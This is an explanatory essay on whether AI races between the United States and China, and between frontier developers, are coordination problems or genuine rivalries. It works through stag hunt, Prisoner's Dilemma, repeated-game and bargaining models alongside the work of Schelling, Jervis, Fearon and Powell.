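# Are AI races between states and companies coordination problems or irreducible rivalries?

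## What is disputed, and how games describe it

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The United States and China are competing for overall leadership in the technology. A few frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, are also racing each other. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trail them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at roughly twice that if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely.

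The races between states and between companies overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which rivalry arose between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Purely commercial races arose especially when governments let companies act freely and ignored the risks.

For companies, the prize is money. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few unencumbered firms competing for market share and investors' cash. Governments want growth and military strength. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China led. The largest prize under discussion is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to impose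 its will on all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) assumes a military advantage of this kind.

Some of the racers say they would rather go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But the big companies went on investing heavily in more capable systems, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated that the industry must slow down and that authoritarian states must not build AI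 first. The dispute can fairly be described as being about whether anyone can achieve both.

The answer matters because the remedies differ. If each side would prefer to hold back and races only because it doubts the other will do the same, inspections, shared standards and treaties can remove that doubt. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no treaty can benefit both, and each side can only try to win or to deter the other from winning.

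A state that mistakes a determined rival for a nervous one may restrain itself and lose, while a state that makes the opposite mistake gives up safety for nothing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments making roughly the second mistake, dropping regulation at home and signing only minimal pledges abroad because they believe AI is a zero-sum race. Its examples include the risk reports of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which are voluntary so that no country has to hamper its own industry.

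### Restraint as a stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the dispute more precise. A game has players, options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each possible outcome. Here, two sides, A and B, can each either show restraint or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

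| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both sides do best when both show restraint, because both get the technology with little risk of disaster. A side that races alone gets the lead but also the danger of rushing, and the other side gets nothing. If both race, the danger remains and neither gains a secure lead.

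If A expects B to restrain, A does better by restraining (4) than by racing (3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2) than by restraining (0). The same holds for B. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. In each, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare.

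A's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B restraining. Restraining gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraining is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds. A side that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to restrain will therefore race, even though both want the same outcome and it bears its rival no ill will.

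The two-thirds threshold depends on these payoffs, and other stag hunts can have different thresholds. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and (on the reading that fits their argument) 2 for racing alone and 0 for the side left behind. With those payoffs, a side does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The more a side expects to lose from a race, whether or not it wins, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back.

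### Counting a rival's gain as a loss

So far each side has cared only about its own payoff. Suppose now that each also minds its rival's success, and subtracts from its own payoff a weight *w* times the payoff of the other:

value to A = A's payoff − *w* × B's payoff

When *w* is 0, the payoffs don't change, and when *w* is 1, a side minds a point for its rival as much as it enjoys a point for itself. Mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4*w* to each side, and mutual racing is worth 2 − 2*w*. A side that races alone still gets 3, because its rival scores 0, and the side left behind gets −3*w*.

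Against a rival that races, racing remains the better reply at every weight. Against a rival that restrains, racing becomes the better reply once 3 exceeds 4 − 4*w*, which happens when *w* passes 0.25. Above that point, racing is better for each side whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is played once, its only equilibrium is the mutual race, and trust cannot help, because a side that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing. Repeated play can change this. The game is still a coordination problem in the broad sense of the term, since both sides prefer an outcome that they fail to reach by acting separately. But they now need some way to punish or prevent cheating, whereas in the stag hunt they needed only reassurance.

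Even a weight below 0.25 makes restraint harder, because it raises the confidence that restraint requires. That confidence is (2 + *w*)/(3 − 3*w*), which rises from 67 per cent at *w* = 0 to 78 per cent at 0.1 and 92 per cent at 0.2. A mild dislike of seeing the other side do well can therefore break an agreement that both sides want.

Above *w* = 0.25, as *w* rises, a treaty benefits each side less and the temptation to break it grows. At *w* = 0.5, moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint gains each side 1 point, and cheating on a rival that restrains gains it 1 more. At *w* = 0.9, those gains are 0.2 and 2.6. At *w* = 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0, and the game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is the clearest case of an irreducible rivalry, a conflict in which no available agreement leaves both sides better off by their own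 standards. Above *w* = 1, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call Deadlock.

A Prisoner's Dilemma can also arise without hostility if the prize for racing alone is large enough. In the table, raising that payoff from 3 to 5 would create one at *w* = 0. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes such a case. Two rival states can keep military parity through a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons, but either would gain a decisive edge by continuing development alone. *GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels depend on the assumed payoffs, which people dispute.

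### What the payoffs leave out

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of AI races already included a comparable weight on the rival's success, which they called enmity. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use a form close to the one above. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its opponent's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses to do more of it loses security whenever its opponent keeps going. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both states cut alignment to the minimum, and they extend the reasoning to competing AI laboratories.

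Catalini and colleagues' security function counts only capability, so it yields a dilemma wherever there is rivalry. A state that scored itself this way would neglect safety even at ψ = 0, when it has no rival to worry about. The function by itself also doesn't make mutual racing a bad outcome. Two equally matched states each score (1 − ψ) times their capability, so as long as ψ is below 1, both score higher when both race. The harm comes from a global optimum for safety that they bring in from outside the function. They leave safety out of the function because domination by an opponent is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. That may well describe how some governments think, but it is an assumption about what governments value, and the Prisoner's Dilemma follows from it.

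Restraint can again be an equilibrium when the payoffs include a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, at a lower rate, with its rival's, so the model has a rivalry coefficient, though not under that name. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt, and when the risk is high, only pacing is.

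Even a fairly small risk can make both players better off if they both develop safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round is a Deadlock, because two players earn 2 points each if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both develop safely. Over a whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 68, multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out their gains. Once the chance of a wipe-out exceeds about 13 per cent, both do better if they both always play safe, though the unsafe move still earns more points in every round.

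States may weigh the danger differently from firms. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which the harm from losing control of a superintelligence can exceed the value of winning. The outcome depends on the size of that harm, the winner's advantage and how far apart the two states are. Either both pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. They stress that states act on the harm as they perceive it. So two governments facing the same technology could believe they are in different games.

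### What the weight is, and whether it can change

The dispute about AI races can now be stated as three questions: how large *w* is, whether it is fixed, and whether payoffs capture the conflict at all.

Nobody has measured *w*, and public remarks are poor evidence for it. The New Indian Express interprets statements by Trump and Bessent as setting the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model to its maximum, but either an enormous prize or hatred of the rival could explain those statements. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that American policy implies "the larger, the better". That could reflect a desire to lead for its own sake, or only fear. Amodei wants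 the largest possible lead because it gives democracies room to slow down, which he could want without any ill will toward the rival.

Some conduct points to a weight below 1. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government with a weight of 1 would mind China's gains as much as it valued its own, so it would have little reason to make a trade that helped both sides equally, although it might still sell if it expected to gain more than China did.

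If *w* comes from fear of what a rival would do with its gains, it can fall as that fear does. Political scientists call gains measured against a rival's "relative gains", and a state at risk of attack has good reason to measure gains this way, but less reason once it no longer expects an attack. If *w* comes from an older or deeper hostility, guarantees about AI may not lower it.

What each side believes about the other's weight matters as much as its own. If A has a *w* of 0 but thinks B's is above 0.25, A expects B to race whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race too, however friendly its intentions. Such beliefs are easy to find. Qi Xijia's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown and American refusals of one as two versions of the same plan to contain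 China, and who attribute both to a zero-sum mindset. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), in The Daily Jagran, reports that Xi Jinping has described AI as a "symphony of international cooperation", but an American official who expects China to race will probably discount that too.

Four views of the races give different answers to the three questions. Those who see a failure of trust hold that *w* is low or that the common danger outweighs it, so each side would restrain itself if it trusted the other to do the same. Those who see a commitment problem agree that both sides could gain from a bargain, but doubt that either can make a believable promise when it might later profit from breaking it and no one could stop it. Readers of the German jurist Carl Schmitt see the conflict as political enmity, a relation between groups prepared to fight each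 other, with no higher rule to settle it. The last view draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and René Girard, who studied how people copy one another's desires. It holds that each side's effort forces the other to make a greater one, that the two grow more alike as they compete, and that the race itself raises *w*.

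## The case that the races are coordination problems

Two enemies with opposing goals can still share an interest in avoiding war. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of bargaining between opponents whose interests partly overlap. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later listed strikes, price wars and blackmail among the book's subjects, alongside war. In a strike, the union and the employer disagree about wages, but both lose money every day the plant is idle, and neither wants to win by bankrupting the company.

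In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a visit from a former British defence minister who was writing about disarmament. The visitor had always known that enemies could have common interests, but he had assumed these were separate from the conflict. The book taught him that the common interests and the conflict were part of the same structure. If that is right, the United States and China don't have to become friends before they bargain over AI, because the harm each could do to the other gives them something to bargain about.

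Schelling and Morton Halperin applied the idea to weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2019). *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, describes how enemies could collaborate to make war less likely, limit any war that did come, and reduce the cost and risk of preparing for it. Such cooperation did not have to mean fewer weapons. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls that some American analysts of the late 1950s thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. A country whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them at the first alarm.

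### Why states that want peace still arm

Jervis, a political scientist, starts from the stag hunt and asks why states find it harder than hunters do to reach the outcome they all want. One reason is that a government satisfied with its position today may not be satisfied tomorrow, and leaders cannot bind their successors. Another is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

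Leaders often miss this effect of their own arms. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. A government that reasons this way will treat a rival's alarm as proof of the rival's bad intentions.

Something similar may be happening with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic presents the lead as a way for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Ferguson thinks China's leaders could reasonably fear that the United States will use its lead to strike before they catch up.

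### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. If defence costs less than attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response can be smaller again, and the race dies down. If attack costs less, each increase calls for at least as large a response. And if the side that strikes first is likely to win, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

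The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade another country, and Russia's railways, built to a broader gauge than its neighbours', complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including its own. When states can see the difference, peaceful ones can recognise one another, arm without causing alarm, and get some warning when another state begins to buy weapons for conquest.

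Offensive weapons are often hard to tell from defensive ones. A tank can lead an invasion or help cut one off. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

Together the two variables produce four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
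|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The security dilemma remains, but rivals may all be able to feel safe |
| **States can tell attack from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis finds no case that fully fits the doubly dangerous world, though Europe before 1914 came close. Most periods of history have been nearer to the world in which defence has the advantage but is hard to tell apart from attack. Beliefs matter as much as technology. Before 1914, statesmen expected whoever attacked to win quickly, but the war showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe could have lived in the doubly stable world if statesmen had understood this earlier. Some dangerous rivalries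 might therefore ease if both sides learned more about the weapons they already had.

It is unclear where AI belongs in the table. Ferguson addresses the question only for hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Ferguson discusses Naveen Krishnan's argument that such models favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and repair every flaw first.

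Attack and defence are also hard to tell apart here, because a search for flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos under a scheme called Project Glasswing, which it presented as a way to protect important software. Ferguson sees the scheme as a threat to Anthropic's rivals too. For now, then, AI hacking looks closest to the doubly dangerous world.

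That may not last. Ferguson allows that the advantage could return to defenders. Governments could also make attack and defense easier to tell apart, because a state that repairs its own software threatens others no more than one that builds a fort. But Krishnan argues from the tasks that attackers and defenders face, and he doesn't measure how often each succeeds. Hacking is also only one use of AI. If a lead in AI brought a decisive strategic advantage, attack would have the largest possible edge over defense.

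Cooperation also depends on how much cheating a state can survive. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait when trouble arose on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to react early. A country with a lead in AI can likewise survive being cheated for a while. But Jervis points out that a state made safe by superior power is also in a position to exploit others. By his reasoning, defences that cannot be used to threaten anyone would help cooperation more than a longer lead would.

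The remedies for a security dilemma can fail badly against a real aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because they thought the First World War had been avoidable, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In a later article, *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis recast a long dispute between two schools of international politics. Realists stress states' fear for their survival, while neoliberals place more hope in institutions. Jervis argued that they disagree less about how much conflict there is than about whether it is unnecessary, given what states need to be secure. People who call the AI races coordination problems are making the neoliberals' claim that much of the conflict is unnecessary.

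### How repetition sustains restraint

Trust cannot make restraint the rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, but repetition can. Players who expect to meet again have more reason to show restraint, because it can win future cooperation, and less reason to cheat, because the other side can retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) draws on his work.

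Repetition can give each side a reason to hold back, as the payoff table introduced earlier shows. At *w* = 0.5, each side gets 2 points a round if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. Suppose the two sides agree to hold back, and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats once. Compared with keeping the agreement, a side that cheats gains 1 point immediately and then loses 1 point in every later round.

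Whether that is worth doing depends on δ (delta), the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Losing 1 point in every later round costs δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The pact holds if this is at least 1, and so δ must be at least 0.5. For any *w* from 0.25 up to 1, a cheat gains 4*w* − 1 at once and loses 2 − 2*w* in each later round, so the pact holds if

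δ ≥ (4*w* − 1)/(1 + 2*w*)

At *w* = 0.9, δ must be at least about 0.93. At *w* = 1, the cheater faces no later penalty, so no such threat can deter cheating.

Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the game will end. For a perfectly patient side, δ is the probability of another round, so a δ of 0.5 means that it expects one more round on average, and 0.93 means about 13. The length of a round depends on how quickly each side notices cheating and responds. Thirteen rounds last six and a half years if that takes six months, and just over a year if it takes one month. Faster detection can therefore make a pact workable between more hostile rivals.

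The threat to race forever is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but a single misunderstanding ends the pact. Askell and colleagues cite Axelrod's earlier work for the value of some forgiveness, which can keep a mistake from starting a spiral of distrust. But forgiveness also weakens the deterrent. If both sides race for only two rounds after a violation and then return to restraint, δ must be at least 0.62 at *w* = 0.5 to deter cheating. At *w* = 0.9, a side that cheats gains 2.6 points and loses at most 0.4 over the two rounds of racing, so two rounds are not enough to deter cheating.

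Even with a high δ, racing in every round remains an equilibrium. But the whole series of rounds now resembles a stag hunt. Take *w* = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, and let each side choose at the start between the pact with its permanent threat and constant racing:

| | B keeps the pact | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2.5, B gets 7 |
| **A always races** | A gets 7, B gets 2.5 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

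Keeping the pact is now the best response to a rival that keeps it. A does better by keeping the pact if it thinks its rival is more than about 45 per cent likely to do the same, so reassurance becomes useful again.

### A race with a finish line

The main objection to this reasoning is that an AI race may not have a next round. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has to fear retaliation after it, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both race. Since both expect this, neither can deter the other from racing in the round before by threatening to race in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, with weaker incentives to cooperate.

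The pact is harder to sustain if cheating can end the race. Suppose each attempt has some chance of giving the cheater a permanent victory, after which it collects 3 points in every round. With *w* = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the pact then survives only if that chance is at most three in eight. A larger prize for the winner would lower this limit.

One reply is that there may be no finish line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and think that AI development could be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Such a race would leave time for retaliation, though companies would still feel pressure to hurry, especially when the leaders are close together.

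Even if the race has a finish line, nobody knows when anyone will reach it, so the two sides cannot reason backwards from a known last round. The possibility that the race will end lowers δ, but not to zero. If each round carries a 10 per cent chance that the race will end whatever the two sides do, δ is at most 0.9, which is enough to sustain the pact at weights up to about 0.86.

The parties can also divide a large bargain into small steps. Jervis, citing Schelling, observes that if one side cheats on a small transaction, the other loses little and the cheater gains little compared with the benefits of continued cooperation. For AI, this could mean a series of short, limited pauses, each conditional on the other side having kept the last one.

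The argument from the last round works only if that round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, as Katzke and Futerman believe, restraint can still be an equilibrium.

The first three replies are persuasive only if a violator would need several rounds, rather than one undetected round, to turn its violation into a decisive advantage. The last reply can hold even if one round is enough, but only if both governments believe that the winner might be ruined along with the loser.

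### What makes AI developers more likely to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, apply the same reasoning to companies. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level on the understanding that others will too. The companies can go on competing over everything else. A company should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

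Here *p* is the probability that the other company will cooperate, *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone, and *d* of mutual defection. Each of the five corresponds to a factor that makes cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *p* | Companies explain how they decide on releases and admit outside visitors |
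| Shared upside | Higher *a* | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Higher *b* | Joint research makes safety methods available to everyone |
| Low advantage | Lower *c* | Courts and regulators penalise unsafe products |
| Shared downside | Lower *d* | Companies learn how much they would all lose from careless development |

Jervis had listed almost the same changes for states four decades earlier. The factors also affect one another. When two companies are nearly tied, for instance, each gains more from cutting corners, so each has less reason to trust the other. Askell and colleagues treat enmity as raising exposure, because it makes losing to the other company worse. It also reduces the shared upside in the payoff table.

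They explain that drug companies also profit from speed but don't generally race to the bottom on safety, because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. They are less sure these pressures would work on AI developers, whose products are hard for customers or regulators to assess.

Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest that a government regulator able to impose penalties may explain the difference.

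Askell and colleagues make cooperation look easier by assuming that a company either cooperates or defects, and that the other company can see which. They concede that in practice there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. But they also make cooperation look harder by treating companies as if profit were their only motive, which they do not believe, and by using single-round games, which they think overstate the difficulty.

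Their case also depends on a belief, stated without much evidence, that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. Amodei's call for pacing, Altman's agreement and the AI employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* make that belief more plausible than it was in 2019. But a company that meant to keep racing could easily make such statements too.

### Détente through AI arms control

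Ferguson argues for an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China, as part of a wider détente. He also thinks less competition between the two governments would ease the race among American companies. He wants the companies bound by an agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

The Cold War is an awkward precedent for Ferguson's argument, since the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. Ferguson thinks China needs limits now because being behind leaves it vulnerable to American pre-emption. He also thinks the United States can't sustain an open-ended race. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran used up a large share of its stocks of some weapons.

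Both countries also have reason to fear third parties. Ferguson warns that criminals and rogue regimes could use advanced models to make biological weapons or attack payment systems. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. This is the strongest part of his case because it requires little goodwill. If a third party's attack would harm both countries equally, preventing it benefits both at any *w* below 1.

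The two countries that have powerful models share an interest in keeping those models from everyone else, but doing so wouldn't slow their race with each other. They may not have much time to do it, either. Ferguson cites an Anthropic estimate that foreign and open-source models would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

Ferguson's reasoning about China is weaker. A country that is behind has a motive to limit its rival, but freezing both sides where they stand would make its inferiority permanent. China would gain from a pact that restrained the United States more than China, but Washington would find that hard to accept. China would also gain from a pact that made an American attack less likely, but Beijing would have to trust an American government whose posture Ferguson himself calls antagonistic. He fears that China may instead try to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, the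 Taiwanese company whose factories make the advanced chips China lacks.

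## The case that the obstacle is promises nobody can enforce

The kind of détente Ferguson wants would depend on promises that the United States or China might later benefit from breaking. Some political scientists see this commitment problem as a basic cause of war.

### Why a fight leaves room for a deal

Wars are destructive, yet states keep fighting them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that this is harder to explain than it looks, because both sides would have done better to agree before fighting to whatever terms the war ended on.

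He imagines two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B shares *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize. Both then do better than by fighting if they accept any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The more a fight would cost, the wider this range is.

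Fearon therefore considers the usual explanations of war incomplete. The lack of a world government, or the security dilemma, may explain why states fear each other, but not why they fail to find a deal that would spare them the losses of war. The same reasoning applies to an AI race. If racing wastes money and adds to a danger both sides share, some division of the benefits should suit both better than racing for them.

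Enmity narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose each person in the $100 example subtracts *w* times the other's result from his own, as in the payoff table introduced earlier. At *w* = 0.5, both prefer a split to fighting only if each gets between about $43 and $57. At 0.9 the limits are about $49 and $51, and at 1, where the contest is zero-sum, no split is better for both. The argument that a deal always exists therefore holds only if the rivals don't hate each other that much.

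### Three ways to miss the deal

Fearon finds three reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders had expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

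States also hide their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But a state that reveals such an advantage may lose it, since the enemy can prepare. A government with a secret lead in AI would also have to choose between revealing the lead and protecting it.

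Another possible reason for war is that some prizes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or leave the result to chance. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

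Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Two states that would fight over an indivisible territory could instead hold a lottery with the same odds of winning, and both would avoid the damage of a war. They don't because the loser could refuse to hand the territory over. A decisive strategic advantage in AI looks like an indivisible prize, since two rivals cannot both have it. By Powell's reasoning, they could still agree to share the benefits if the winner could be trusted to do so.

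### A prize divided over three periods

Powell mainly argues that promises fail when power is about to shift far and fast. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 100 in each of three periods. A war now would give each side an even chance of winning all three prizes and cost each side 10, so each could expect 140. Splitting the prizes evenly would give each side 150, so both would prefer that to war if they could rely on it.

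Now suppose that after the first period A's chance of winning a war will rise to 90 per cent. B could then expect only 10 from fighting over the remaining 200 (a tenth of 200, less the cost of 10). If A will leave B no more than that once it is stronger, B gets at most 110 in total, even if it receives the whole of the first prize, so it does better by fighting now.

| A's later chance of winning | What B could get later by fighting | Most B can get by waiting | B's choice, if war now is worth 140 |
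|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 190 | Accepts a deal |
| 75% | 40 | 140 | Is indifferent |
| 90% | 10 | 110 | Fights |

Peace therefore survives only if A's later chance of winning is at most 75 per cent. A might promise B a larger share, but B would not believe a promise that left A with less than A could get by fighting. The most generous promise B could believe raises the limit to 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, A could get 170 by fighting, which leaves 30 for B. With the first prize, B would have 130 in total, which is less than the 140 needed for peace.

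Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in what it can secure by force is larger than what peace would save. Here, what A can secure by force rises from 140 to 170, a gain of 30, while peace would save the two sides only 20 in total.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance rises to 70 per cent in the second period and reaches 90 only in the third. B could then still expect 50 from fighting at the start of the second period. If it also collects the first prize, waiting can bring it up to 150, so a deal is possible even though A ends up just as strong. Pacing AI development could help in the same way, by giving the side that is falling behind time to collect what the other has promised.

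Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins three times in four, each side can expect $55 from attacking first, and no split gives both that much. A side that waits in order to negotiate gives the other the advantage of striking first.

Bargains over sources of power, such as high ground on a border, can fail in a similar way, because each concession strengthens the side that receives it. Concessions need not cause a war if each changes that side's chance of winning only slightly. In Powell's version, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, fighting is certain only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by about 11 percentage points or more. Advanced chips may be such a source of power, but one licensed shipment probably shifts the chance of winning by much less.

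The theory fits some cases badly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that a rising state in Fearon's and Powell's models has every reason to keep the peace while its power grows. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. A country that is gaining ground in AI may likewise be less patient than a rising state in these models.

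### How far AI would shift power

If the United States expected to build far more capable systems than China, it would be in A's position and China in B's. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays published by the research organisation RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous that would be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can match people at most valuable tasks.

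In one of the essays, Fearon thinks that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of states with nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once could not test its plan under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. A perfect defence would be just as hard to build. So even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. In the example, AGI might make A much richer without raising its chance of conquering B to anywhere near 90 per cent. B would then have less reason to fight early.

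This is a strong reply to the idea that a lead in AI would settle everything, but it reassures only governments that believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

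Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because each side would know more about the other's capabilities. That would help if the problem were private information. But a faster race also shifts power faster, which could do harm if the problem were that neither side can commit to keeping its promises.

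Powell gives a case in which better information made war more likely. British leaders had hoped to satisfy Hitler with concessions, but after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became surer of his aims and more willing to fight. If China learned for certain that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming lead, it too might become more willing to act.

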